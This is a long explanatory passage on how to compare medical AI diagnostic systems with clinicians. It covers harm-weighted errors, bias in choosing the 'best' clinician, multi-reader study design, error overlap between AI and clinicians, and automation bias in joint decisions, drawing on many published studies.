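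The study's main results cover 20 language models and four AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Omissions made up more than 80% of these severe errors. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing would have made a severe error in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than doing nothing.

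Missed cases also account for most of the fictional AI's score, at 300 of its 354 points. An evaluation that focused on false positives would overlook most of the harm in either example.

Some features of NOHARM probably inflate the share of omissions. The grading program often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor asking a quick question may not expect in the reply. The physicians also rated only medical harm, so a system was not penalized for the money and time spent on unnecessary tests it recommended. However, an error of either omission or commission counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

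Wu and colleagues also calculated an overall score in which mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. They tried many sets of weights and chose one for which small changes barely affected the ranking of the systems. This makes the ranking less dependent on the exact weights, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. On the same score, 101 generalist physicians did better with AI assistance than without it, but still worse than many of the AI systems alone.

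### Who should set the weights

In the retinal study by De Fauw and colleagues, the acid-base study and NOHARM, researchers or physicians set the weights. Physicians know the likely consequences of each error, such as how often an untreated clot kills, but how much a patient should mind a false alarm is not a medical question. *Beyond accuracy* (Habibzadeh, 2026) recommends taking the ratio from expert consensus, decision analysis, health economics or clinical guidelines, and reporting it beside the result. Patients would influence the ratio only indirectly, if they were consulted for the analysis or guideline.

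When researchers do ask patients, the answers can differ greatly from the weights that doctors use. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which patients and professionals chose between hypothetical screening tests for bowel cancer. Both groups valued finding disease much more than avoiding false positives. On average, they would accept 2,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer, but only six to find one more polyp. An earlier study found that women would accept 500 false-positive mammograms to find one more breast cancer.

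Taken literally, a ratio of 2,250 to 1 means that someone should have a colonoscopy whenever the chance of cancer is above about 1 in 2,250. Many people who gave such answers might refuse a colonoscopy at that risk. A survey can make death from cancer vivid while false positives remain just a number, so these ratios are better evidence of which error people think is worse than of how much worse they think it is.

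Direct measurements of the harm are no more precise. The review *Disutility associated with cancer screening programs* found five studies of false positives in breast screening, with estimated losses ranging from zero to 0.26 quality-adjusted life years (one is equal to a year in full health). If a missed cancer took away five of these years, it would be at least 19 times as bad as a false positive, and the ratio would have no upper limit because the lowest estimate for a false positive is zero.

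Patients also weigh errors differently. In the prostate example, a younger man with children at school may want any dangerous cancer found, while an older man may dread the biopsy more. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked two samples of the British public to weigh prevented cancers and deaths against overdiagnoses, false positives and false negatives, and analysed how preferences varied among the respondents. Analysing this variation is sensible because an average weight can fall between those of two groups and suit neither.

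Doctors have their own reasons to weigh errors differently from patients. A doctor may face a complaint over a missed cancer but seldom over an unnecessary scan, while the patient spends a fortnight waiting for the scan result. A doctor can ask what a patient prefers during a consultation, but a hospital can't do that when it chooses an AI system for everyone. The system's false alarms would also mostly affect different people from those whose diseases it would catch. It is probably best for clinicians to estimate the consequences of each error and for a panel that includes patients to weigh them, before anyone sees the two matrices.

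### Trying other weights

Since no set of weights will satisfy everyone, a study should show what happens under several. For the fictional clinician and AI, a lower score is better:

| Weights for false alarm, wrong disease, missed pneumonia or heart failure, missed embolism | 400 people, half healthy: clinician | 400 people: AI | 1,000 people, 95% healthy: clinician | 1,000 people: AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
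| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60 | 60 | 195 | 69 |
| 1, 2, 5, 20 | 110 | 354 | 208 | 143 |
| 1, 2, 5, 50 | 140 | 684 | 215 | 225 |
| 10, 2, 5, 20 | 470 | 462 | 1,918 | 656 |

In the emergency department with 400 people, only the strange weights in the last row favour the AI, so the conclusion that the clinician does less harm holds under any reasonable weights. In the mostly healthy clinic, the ranking changes when a missed embolism weighs more than 46. Reasonable people could choose a weight above or below 46, so the study should report this break-even value and let the hospital choose the weight.

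The range of weights has to include those a critic might choose. A 2026 review of AI screening for diabetic eye disease, *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening*, considers ratios such as 10 to 1 and 20 to 1 between a missed case and an unnecessary referral. Those ratios would not satisfy staff at an overloaded eye clinic who think 3 to 1 is right. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* covers a wider range, showing net benefit at thresholds from 5% to 95%, but it bases its conclusions on a range fixed in advance, 5% to 30%. A missed cancer is treated as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral for further checks at the 5% threshold, and 2.3 times as bad at 30%.

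Varying the weights doesn't account for chance. If 4 of 24 patients are wrongly called normal, that count is equally uncertain under any weights, and putting a heavier weight on a rare error makes the score depend more on a few people. A study should therefore give an interval for the difference in harm under each set of weights, and print both matrices in full so that readers can apply their own weights.

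## What one clinician, or the best clinician, can stand for

The fictional clinician's matrix describes one person. Real studies often test several clinicians, each with their own matrix, and researchers who want a single comparator may pick the clinician with the highest score.

Comparing an AI system with only the best clinician sets a demanding standard, because a system that matches the best of ten clinicians has presumably matched the other nine. One person's confusion matrix is also easy to read and shows habits that occur together in that person. Adding up several people's matrices can hide those habits. If one clinician diagnoses pneumonia too often and another too rarely, their combined totals may look balanced.

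### How much of a best score is luck

Suppose ten clinicians are all truly 80% accurate and each diagnoses 100 patients. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of four points, so most of them will score between 76% and 84%, but the highest of the ten scores will average about 86%. An AI system with a true accuracy of 83% is more accurate than every one of these clinicians, but it would usually score lower than the top-scoring clinician.

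The more clinicians there are, and the fewer cases each one sees, the higher the best score climbs. If everyone is truly 80% accurate, the expected best scores are:

| Clinicians tested | 25 cases each | 100 cases each | 400 cases each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 89% | 85% | 82% |
| 10 | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 84% |

The effect is somewhat smaller when all the clinicians see the same patients and some are easy. If every clinician diagnoses 60 of the 100 patients correctly and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 40, the average accuracy is still 80%, but the best of ten clinicians can expect to score about 85%.

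If the ten clinicians diagnosed 100 new patients, the earlier winner would be expected to score 80%, because luck doesn't carry over. This is called regression to the mean. Real clinicians differ in skill, so a winner usually keeps part of the lead on new patients. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of three points, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of four. The scores then have a standard deviation of five points (the square root of 3² + 4²), and the best of ten will score about 88%. Only 9/25 of that clinician's lead over the average is due to skill, so the same clinician would score about 83% on new patients. An AI with a true accuracy of 85% would tend to score lower than this clinician on the first set of patients but higher on the new set.

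To keep luck in the selection from affecting the result, researchers can choose the best clinician on one set of cases and compare that person with the AI on another. With 200 cases, they can choose on the first 100 and compare on the rest, then swap the halves and average the two results. If a different clinician does best on each half, the study has no clear best clinician. Researchers can also choose someone before the test, for example by years of experience, which removes the luck but still compares the AI with only one person.

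*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 general physicians on very hard published cases. On average they diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly, and the best physician diagnosed 41%. Each physician completed only about 36 cases, so even if all 21 had been equally able, the best would have scored about 33%. Luck could explain much of the best physician's lead, but probably not all of it, because only about one in 20 such groups of equally able physicians would have a top score as high as 41%. This does not affect the main result, because the AI system was right in about 80% of cases.

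The same selection mistake can also favour the AI, as when a study tests a dozen language models and compares the best one with the average clinician.

### A best reader who did not exist

"Best" also depends on what the researchers measure. Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, compared a program with 11 specialist radiologists on 50 X-ray studies of dogs and cats. Each radiologist read about half of the studies. The paper compares the AI with the worst, median and best radiologist, but it picks them afresh for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Here are four of the radiologists and the AI, with balanced accuracy added:

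| Reader | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist 1 | 91.0% | 77.9% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| AI | 90.2% | 68.8% | 94.4% | 81.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 88.9% | 64.3% | 92.6% | 78.5% |
| Radiologist 9 | 86.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Radiologist 11 | 82.2% | 94.8% | 79.8% | 87.3% |

The "best radiologist" has radiologist 1's accuracy and specificity and radiologist 11's sensitivity. Anyone who really combined that sensitivity and specificity would be right about 94% of the time, which none of the 11 managed. Radiologist 11 is also the "worst radiologist" for accuracy and specificity. (The paper's text gives the highest sensitivity as 92%, but its table has 94.8%.)

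Ndiaye and colleagues disclose that they re-chose the readers, and the figures are fair as upper and lower limits. The problem is the paper's conclusion that the AI performs almost as well as the best veterinary radiologist, which sounds like a claim about one person. The most accurate person was radiologist 1, who found 78% of the abnormalities, while the AI found 69%.

Accuracy is a strange way to choose the best reader here, because 84% of the findings were normal. A reader who called every finding normal would have been 84% accurate, more accurate than radiologist 11, who missed the fewest abnormalities. The AI ranks second out of 12 on accuracy but eleventh on balanced accuracy. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for ROC curves, radiologist 11 is the best at separating normal from abnormal findings, and the AI is ninth.

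Weighting errors by their harm would change the choice of best clinician again. Radiologist 11 has more false positives than radiologist 1 but fewer misses, and does less harm overall if a missed abnormality is more than about four times as bad as a false positive. Researchers who choose the best clinician by accuracy, in a test where most patients are healthy, are therefore likely to choose one who is reluctant to report abnormalities, and whose confusion matrix will show few false positives and many misses.

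Some of radiologist 11's false positives may also have been correct. The reference was the majority view of all readers of the study, including the AI, with ties counted as abnormal. A radiologist who noticed a real abnormality that most other readers missed would have been marked wrong.

### From one clinician to clinicians in general

The fictional clinician diagnosed pneumonia in 30 of 200 healthy people, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. That interval estimates the same clinician's rate over more patients. It doesn't account for differences between clinicians, so the matrix can't support a claim like "clinicians over-diagnose pneumonia".

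The veterinary radiologists show how wrong such a claim can be. A researcher who had tested only radiologist 11 would have reported that the AI cut the false-positive rate by 72% (from 20.2% to 5.6%) but missed six times as many abnormalities. With radiologist 1, the reduction would have been only an eighth. With radiologist 3, the AI would have done slightly better on both kinds of error.

Much of this variation is in the operating point, or how readily each radiologist calls something abnormal. The radiologists who found more abnormalities generally also had more false positives, as expected if they have fairly similar ability but different thresholds. Colleagues who trained in the same department may share a threshold, so ten clinicians from one hospital are weaker evidence about the profession than ten from different hospitals.

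Clinicians also differ in ways unrelated to thresholds, such as how they rank possible diagnoses. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in hormone disorders for a main diagnosis and three alternatives in each of 82 difficult cases. One junior specialist named the right disease among the four in 63% of cases but put it first in only 15%. If that person had been the only comparator, a reader might have concluded that doctors think of the right disease but can't rank it correctly. The other four junior specialists put the right disease first in 35% to 46% of cases.

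### Treating clinicians as a sample

Statisticians deal with this by treating both the clinicians and the patients as samples from larger groups. Suppose clinicians average 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of five points between individuals. If one clinician diagnoses 400 patients, the score estimates the profession's average to within about 11 points either way. With 10,000 patients, the margin is still about 10 points, because adding patients doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether this clinician is typical. If ten clinicians diagnose 40 patients each, which is also 400 diagnoses, the margin falls to about five points.

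A study with one clinician can't provide its own margin of error, because measuring the five-point spread between clinicians requires testing others. Most published intervals for a single clinician leave out this spread.

The usual solution in radiology is a multi-reader, multi-case study. In its strongest form, every clinician reads every case, whereas MIRA's board-certified physicians each had different cases. In 1992, Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published a widely used method for analyzing these studies. It leaves out one case at a time to measure how much each reader's area under the ROC curve depends on that case, then separates the variation due to readers from the variation due to cases. The resulting confidence interval is meant to apply to new readers as well as new patients.

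Such a study still needs enough readers. With three or four, the estimate of how much clinicians vary is very rough, so the interval should be wide. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating the readers as fixed, which is legitimate if they claim only that the AI did better or worse than those particular readers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this kind of study in its guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, revised in 2022. The agency asks for readers who represent the doctors who will use the device, so a panel of professors would be the wrong sample for a device meant for general radiologists. It also asks for an analysis that allows for variation among both readers and cases. Because the guidance mainly concerns devices that help a reader, its standard comparison is between the same readers with and without the device. It is less useful for comparing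 an AI working alone with clinicians.

### Why the average clinician can look too weak

Average sensitivity and average specificity can make a group of clinicians look worse than any of them is. For example, two fictional clinicians separate ill from healthy people equally well. One diagnoses readily, with a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 65.5%. The other is reluctant to diagnose, with a sensitivity of 65.5% and a specificity of 94.5%. Their average sensitivity and average specificity are both 80%.

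The two clinicians' points lie on the same ROC curve. Because the curve bulges towards the top left corner, the average of the two points, which is halfway between them, falls below it. Under the bell-curve assumption, either clinician could reach a sensitivity of about 88% at a specificity of 80% by moving their threshold. An AI with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80% would appear to beat the average, although it discriminates less well than either clinician.

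The gap between the readers' average and a typical reader's curve depends on how much the readers' thresholds differ. The 11 veterinary radiologists average 82.1% sensitivity and 88.3% specificity, less than two percentage points of sensitivity below a typical radiologist's curve, so averaging understates the accuracy of readers like these only slightly.

If the clinicians rated how strongly they suspected disease, researchers can average their ROC curves instead of their single points. If the clinicians only answered yes or no, researchers can fit one curve through all the points with a method borrowed from meta-analysis. Both methods let researchers compare the AI with a curve that reflects how well a typical clinician distinguishes patients who have the disease from those who don't.

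But the plain averages correctly describe what patients get if they see either of the two fictional clinicians at random, which is 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Replacing both clinicians with the AI would catch more disease at the same rate of false alarms. Having the two clinicians agree on a threshold would catch even more, but a hospital would only discover that option from the curve.

### Who the AI should face

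Few patients see the best clinician in a group, and many see more than one clinician. In much of Europe, for example, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The right comparator depends on what the hospital wants to know:

| Comparator | Question it can answer | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best clinician, chosen on other cases | Does the AI match the top of the group? | Few patients see this person |
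| Average of many clinicians | What would change if the AI replaced one of them at random? | Can understate how well clinicians discriminate |
| Groups by experience | Which clinicians does the AI outperform? | Needs several people in each group |
| Majority vote of a panel | Does the AI match pooled judgment? | Hides individual habits, and few patients get a vote |
| Clinicians with their usual tools and colleagues | How does the AI compare with present care? | Harder to control |

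The last row can greatly change a result. The prostate MRI system clearly beat radiologists in a reader study but only equalled the original hospital readings.

Studies commonly group clinicians by experience, which is often informative. In the skin cancer study, the AI outperformed beginners at naming lesions but did not outperform the most experienced dermatologists. Such a comparison is weaker when a group contains only one clinician.

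#### One senior specialist

That is the position in the study by Huang and colleagues. Their AI system, PULSE, combines a language model with a search of the medical literature. It put the right disease first in 57.3% of the 82 cases, and the only senior specialist in the study did so in 65.9%. Junior specialists averaged 34.6% and residents 23.4%. (The text gives eight people in each of the two junior groups, but the averages fit only the five that a figure mentions.)

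The paper describes PULSE as matching senior specialist performance because the specialist's lead of seven cases was not significant (p = 0.25). That p-value implies that the specialist alone diagnosed about 17 cases correctly and PULSE alone about ten. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about four percentage points in PULSE's favour to 21 in the specialist's, which is much too wide to establish a match.

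Even that interval applies only to this specialist. The best and worst junior specialists were 32 points apart, nearly four times the gap between PULSE and the senior. If senior specialists vary as much as the juniors did, and this one is average, about one in four of them would score below PULSE on the same cases. The study could then have found that PULSE scored higher than a senior specialist or much lower, depending on which one took part.

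PULSE's lead over the junior groups is much better supported. The tests of that lead represented each group by a majority vote, presumably counting the group as right when most of its members were. This probably made the junior doctors look weaker, although the paper calls it conservative. A majority does better than its members only if they are usually right. Five doctors who are each right 35% of the time, independently of one another, produce a correct majority in only about 24% of cases. PULSE's 23-point lead over the junior specialists' average doesn't depend on the majority vote.

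#### The majority of 11 pathologists

Voting greatly reduces a panel's errors when its members are usually right. In the study of fetal clefts, three senior radiologists voting together made less than half as many errors as the best of them made alone. A good panel can therefore be harder to match than its best member.

Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, set an AI program against the majority view of 11 pathologists on 150 slides of prostate tissue. Two specialists in such tissue had set the reference diagnosis. The results were very close:

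| | AI | Majority of 11 pathologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed, of 109 | 0 | 2 |
| Benign slides called cancer, of 41 | 3 | 2 |
| All errors | 3 | 4 |

These numbers are too small to show a difference in either kind of error. But "comparable to the consensus" may understate the program's overall accuracy, since one or two pathologists usually read a biopsy, and a typical pathologist may well make more errors than the panel. The paper gives only the consensus, so readers can't check this.

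The consensus matrix is also a poor guide to any one pathologist's errors. If 11 pathologists were each right on 90% of slides and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about three slides in 10,000. The vote leaves only the errors that at least six of the 11 share, such as the two missed cancers, both small patches of low-grade tumour. One pathologist might have called a dozen benign slides cancer without any of those errors appearing in the table.

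The voting rule also sets the panel's operating point. If a slide counted as cancer whenever at least three of the 11 panel members called it cancer, the same answers would probably give fewer missed cancers and more false positives. Saraf and colleagues could report the panel's results for every possible vote threshold, giving a curve instead of a single point.

#### Generalists, with and without references

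The largest gap between an AI and doctors comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO. This system uses a language model to simulate a panel of five doctors who debate what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues tested it on 304 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. For comparison, 21 physicians, 17 of them in primary care, worked on the 56 most recent cases through a text chat. They could not use search engines or other online sources.

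The ban was reasonable because the cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer, and some search engines now add summaries written by AI. But doctors normally look things up, especially when a case is strange. The headline result, that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as the physicians (80% to 20%), came from the test with the ban in place.

A later version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83%, while physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. Giving physicians references cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

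No choice among these generalists would reverse the result, since even the best of the 21 was about 40 points behind in the earlier version. The study included no specialist teams, so it doesn't show how other kinds of doctors would do. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who finishes the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with hospital teams of generalists and specialists.

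Individual generalists who can consult reference materials are the right comparison for a clinic with no specialists within reach, and the AI has a large lead over them. But the same figures are little evidence of whether the AI would do better than the care patients already get at a teaching hospital.

Existing data could answer part of the team question. The 21 physicians gave 764 diagnoses on 56 cases, or about 14 per case, which is enough to see how often their most common answer was right. That answer would be a fairer comparison for a system that simulates a panel, although a group of 14 generalists still lacks a specialist's expertise.

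Neither comparison could show which side over-diagnoses. Nori and colleagues point out that they could not measure false positives because none of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients would talk to MAI-DxO and researchers would compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. If those physicians include specialists and can consult colleagues as usual, the study could compare MAI-DxO with the hospital's normal care.

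## What the two error profiles mean for working together

Most hospitals that buy an AI system will keep their clinicians, so they need to know how well the two can perform together. That depends on how often both are wrong about the same patient, which is called error overlap. To measure it, researchers need the kind of table used for McNemar's test, which counts the cases that both got right, that only one got right and that both got wrong. Two separate confusion matrices can't show the overlap because they don't identify the patients.

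Suppose two diagnosticians each make 60 errors among 400 patients, or 15%:

| Errors they share | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Best result for the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 280 | 120 | 0 | 100% |
| 9, as expected by chance | 289 | 102 | 9 | 97.8% |
| 30 | 310 | 60 | 30 | 92.5% |
| All 60 | 340 | 0 | 60 | 85% |

The last column assumes that someone always picks the right answer when only one of the two diagnosticians has it. Someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would be right 85% of the time in every row, which is no better than either one alone.

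The matrices limit how many errors the two can share. The fictional clinician was wrong about only five people with an embolism, so the two can share at most five errors in that category. Adding up the limits for all four categories gives at most 32 shared errors, so the best result for this pair is between 92% and 100%.

Diagnosticians usually share more errors than chance predicts. MIRA and the board-certified physicians were both wrong in 20 of their 311 cases, while independent errors would have coincided in about eight. If the pair had always chosen the correct diagnosis when either had it, their accuracy would have been 93.6%, compared with 87.8% for MIRA alone.

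### Cases that defeat both

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physicians in Poland with five AI systems on 150 simulated primary-care consultations. The systems were Doctorina, a patient-facing program built around language models, and four general-purpose models. Doctorina ranked the reference diagnosis first in 82.0% of cases, the general-purpose models in 66.7% to 78.7%, and the physicians in 57.0%.

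All five AI systems got the same eight cases wrong. If their errors were independent, even one such case would be unlikely in a study of this size. In seven of the eight, every physician who had the case was wrong too. Each case had only one or two physicians, and physicians were wrong 43% of the time, so we would expect this in two or three of the eight by chance. Seven is far more than that, although another physician might have solved some of these cases.

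In some of the eight, the available facts may have fitted two diseases about equally well. In 23 of Doctorina's 27 errors, its answer was one of the alternatives that the reference listed.

Nkansah and colleagues also ran Doctorina twice on the 150 cases. The two runs were both right or both wrong in 128 cases, while Doctorina and Kimi K3, a model from another company, were both right or both wrong in 121. Kimi K3 therefore differed from Doctorina only slightly more often than Doctorina differed from itself, so some errors that seem complementary may be random variation.

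Physicians could add more to the work of older models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models, including GPT-4, on 2,133 written cases. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. That is substantial help, but it is below the physicians' 51% across all cases, so the cases that the models missed were harder for physicians too. Pairs of models also gave the same wrong answer more often than a model and a physician did, so a physician's second opinion is more likely than another model's to reveal an error.

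### Auditing the overlap in each hospital

*Complementary Vulnerabilities*, a proposal from October 2026, gives reasons to expect clinicians and language models to make some different errors and some of the same ones. Fatigue affects clinicians but not models. Models invent facts, change their answers when the same facts come in a different order, and accept dangerous assumptions in a question. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up clinicians' habits, and some patients are hard for anyone to diagnose. The paper cites a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently developed versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

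It therefore proposes that each hospital measure how much the model's errors overlap with its clinicians' errors on its own cases before adopting a model. Clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, and the hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information. The hospital then counts the cases where both were right, both were wrong, only the clinician was right, or only the model was right. Because clinicians may behave differently when they see the model's answers, the hospital repeats the audit with clinicians using the model.

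In the paper's example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The clinician's error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (9.5% × 7.5% × 1,000). The actual number is 2.1 times that. The paper suggests 1.2 times the expected number as a possible limit, with a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

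A limit of 1.2 is probably too strict. The estimate is so uncertain that, by the paper's calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. MIRA and its physicians, at 2.4 times, would not meet the limit.

The ratio can also favour the wrong model. The rejected model in the example is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. A model that was wrong in 40% of cases, independently of the clinician, would have a perfect ratio but be right in only 57 of the 95. The proposal also requires adequate accuracy, which should exclude such a model, but the model's accuracy on the cases that clinicians get wrong seems a better main measure.

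### When the clinician has to choose

When a model is right and the clinician is wrong, the model helps only if the clinician accepts its answer. *Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) responds to comments by Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler on an earlier skin cancer study. It sorts the ways a joint decision can go wrong into four types, three of which come from those comments. In the study, 109 physicians decided whether lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, then did so again at least two weeks later with advice from an AI that explained its answers.

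| First answers | Type of joint error | How often it happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | False conflict error: the clinician switches to the wrong answer | 64 of 146 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | True conflict error: the clinician keeps the wrong answer | 160 of 359 |
| Both wrong | False confirmation error: the clinician keeps the wrong answer | 131 of 150 |
| Both right | True confirmation error: the clinician switches to a wrong answer | 58 of 853 |

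The physicians got only part of the possible benefit from the AI's advice. They were right 66% of the time before it and 73% after. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, and someone who always knew whom to believe would have reached 90%. In the 505 disagreements, the physicians ended up right in 56%, only slightly better than chance. They would have been right in 71% if they had always sided with the AI.

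With advice, the 15 best physicians fell from 87% to 81%, while the 20 worst rose from 47% to 64%. If the groups were chosen by their first scores, some of both changes is probably regression to the mean. But false conflict errors are a particular danger for good clinicians because they have more right answers to lose. In the throat biopsy study, for example, pathologists using the AI missed five cancers they had found without it.

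A clinician who agrees with a wrong AI may have made the same error without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations in which physicians could see an AI's suggestions with consultations in which the AI ran hidden in the background. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in about 56% of consultations if they could see it and 39% if they couldn't. Most of the matching errors would therefore probably have happened anyway. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to persuasion or chance (p = 0.09).

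*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which persuasion was much stronger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

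### Hiding the AI's doubtful answers

One way to prevent false conflict errors is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians and 45 cases from real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease), making 135 predictions in total.

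Each clinician worked on three cases without AI and then six with it. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the scores or a message in place of the doubtful ones, saying that the model "defers to you". The main results cover only the 28 predictions that they had selected for hiding, of which about 10% were right:

| Decisions on those 28 predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
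| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the disease who got its treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the disease who didn't get its treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without the disease who got the diagnosis | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Patients with the disease who didn't get the diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its level without AI. But the number of patients clinicians failed to treat was as high as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly higher than without AI. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but chance could explain that. The comparison with no AI is also weaker than the one between the two randomised groups, because every clinician did the cases without AI first.

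The other 107 predictions were right 91% of the time, and both groups always saw them. Treatment accuracy on these was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction, and 83% for those who had some predictions hidden. If all 135 predictions count equally, overall accuracy was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown, and 77% with some hidden. Hiding doubtful predictions seems to have helped on balance, unless missed treatments are much worse than unnecessary ones, as they may be in respiratory failure.

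Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. The group that had used one was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

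Jabbour and colleagues used the reference diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system has to rely on its own confidence, so it would show some wrong answers and hide more of the right ones.

### How PULSE changed physicians' answers

After the five junior specialists had diagnosed the 82 cases alone, Huang and colleagues had them review PULSE's answers. Each specialist corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses. They also changed some right diagnoses to wrong ones, but all five became more accurate overall. Their accuracy ranged from 15% to 46% before the review and from 48% to 56% after it, still below PULSE's 57%.

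The specialists added very little to PULSE. It was wrong in 35 cases, and no specialist was right in more than three of them after seeing its answers. Huang and colleagues report that specialists rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so they had probably got most of these cases wrong before seeing PULSE's answers.

Another six doctors (three junior specialists and three residents) saw PULSE's answers while working on the cases. Each was right in 3 to 14 of the cases PULSE got wrong, but wrong in 6 to 20 of those it got right. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 62%. They seem to have kept more of their independence than the other group, but the two groups were made up of different people, so this doesn't show which way of working is better.

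The AI's diagnoses can also be influenced by the clinician's. In a trial with 70 physicians, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), one group gave GPT-4 their own answers along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a later analysis of 58 cases, in which the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore run the model without showing it the clinician's answer.

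### Four uses for an AI system

An error profile can help a hospital decide what to use an AI system for:

| Use | What the error profile should show | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second reader | The AI finds cases that clinicians miss | More false positives |
| Filter for healthy patients | Almost nobody the AI calls healthy is ill | Nobody checks the patients it clears |
| Deferral of uncertain cases | The AI's errors are mostly among its uncertain answers | Clinicians find the same cases hard |
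| Warnings for named diseases | The AI rarely makes an error that clinicians often make | Clinicians ignore the warnings or trust the AI on other diseases |

A second reader works best when neither reader sees the other's answer first. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) distinguishes this use of AI from showing radiologists its marks while they read. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's result. Mammograms that the AI gave its highest risk score went to a meeting where radiologists could see that result and decide together. The fictional AI would be a poor second reader because it could catch at most the five cases the clinician missed and might add as many as 12 false alarms.

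The AI would be a worse filter, because about one in eight of the people it classifies as healthy are ill. In the mostly healthy clinic, that share would be below 1%, but the AI would still miss about seven cases for every one the clinician misses.

AI can reduce work without missing more cases if the system is sensitive enough or clinicians keep checking. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* cites a mammography trial in which AI support cut the reading workload by 44.3%. The trial found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 participants with AI and 5.9 without it.

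How well deferral works depends on how clinicians do on the cases they receive, which are harder than average. In Bao and colleagues' test of mortality predictions, at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong in 20 of the 33 cases where the agent wrongly predicted whether a patient would die within 90 days. A hospital should therefore test its clinicians on the deferred cases before relying on deferral. It can also defer by disease, for example by having clinicians review every gallbladder, bile duct or pancreas diagnosis, where this agent made all its confident errors.

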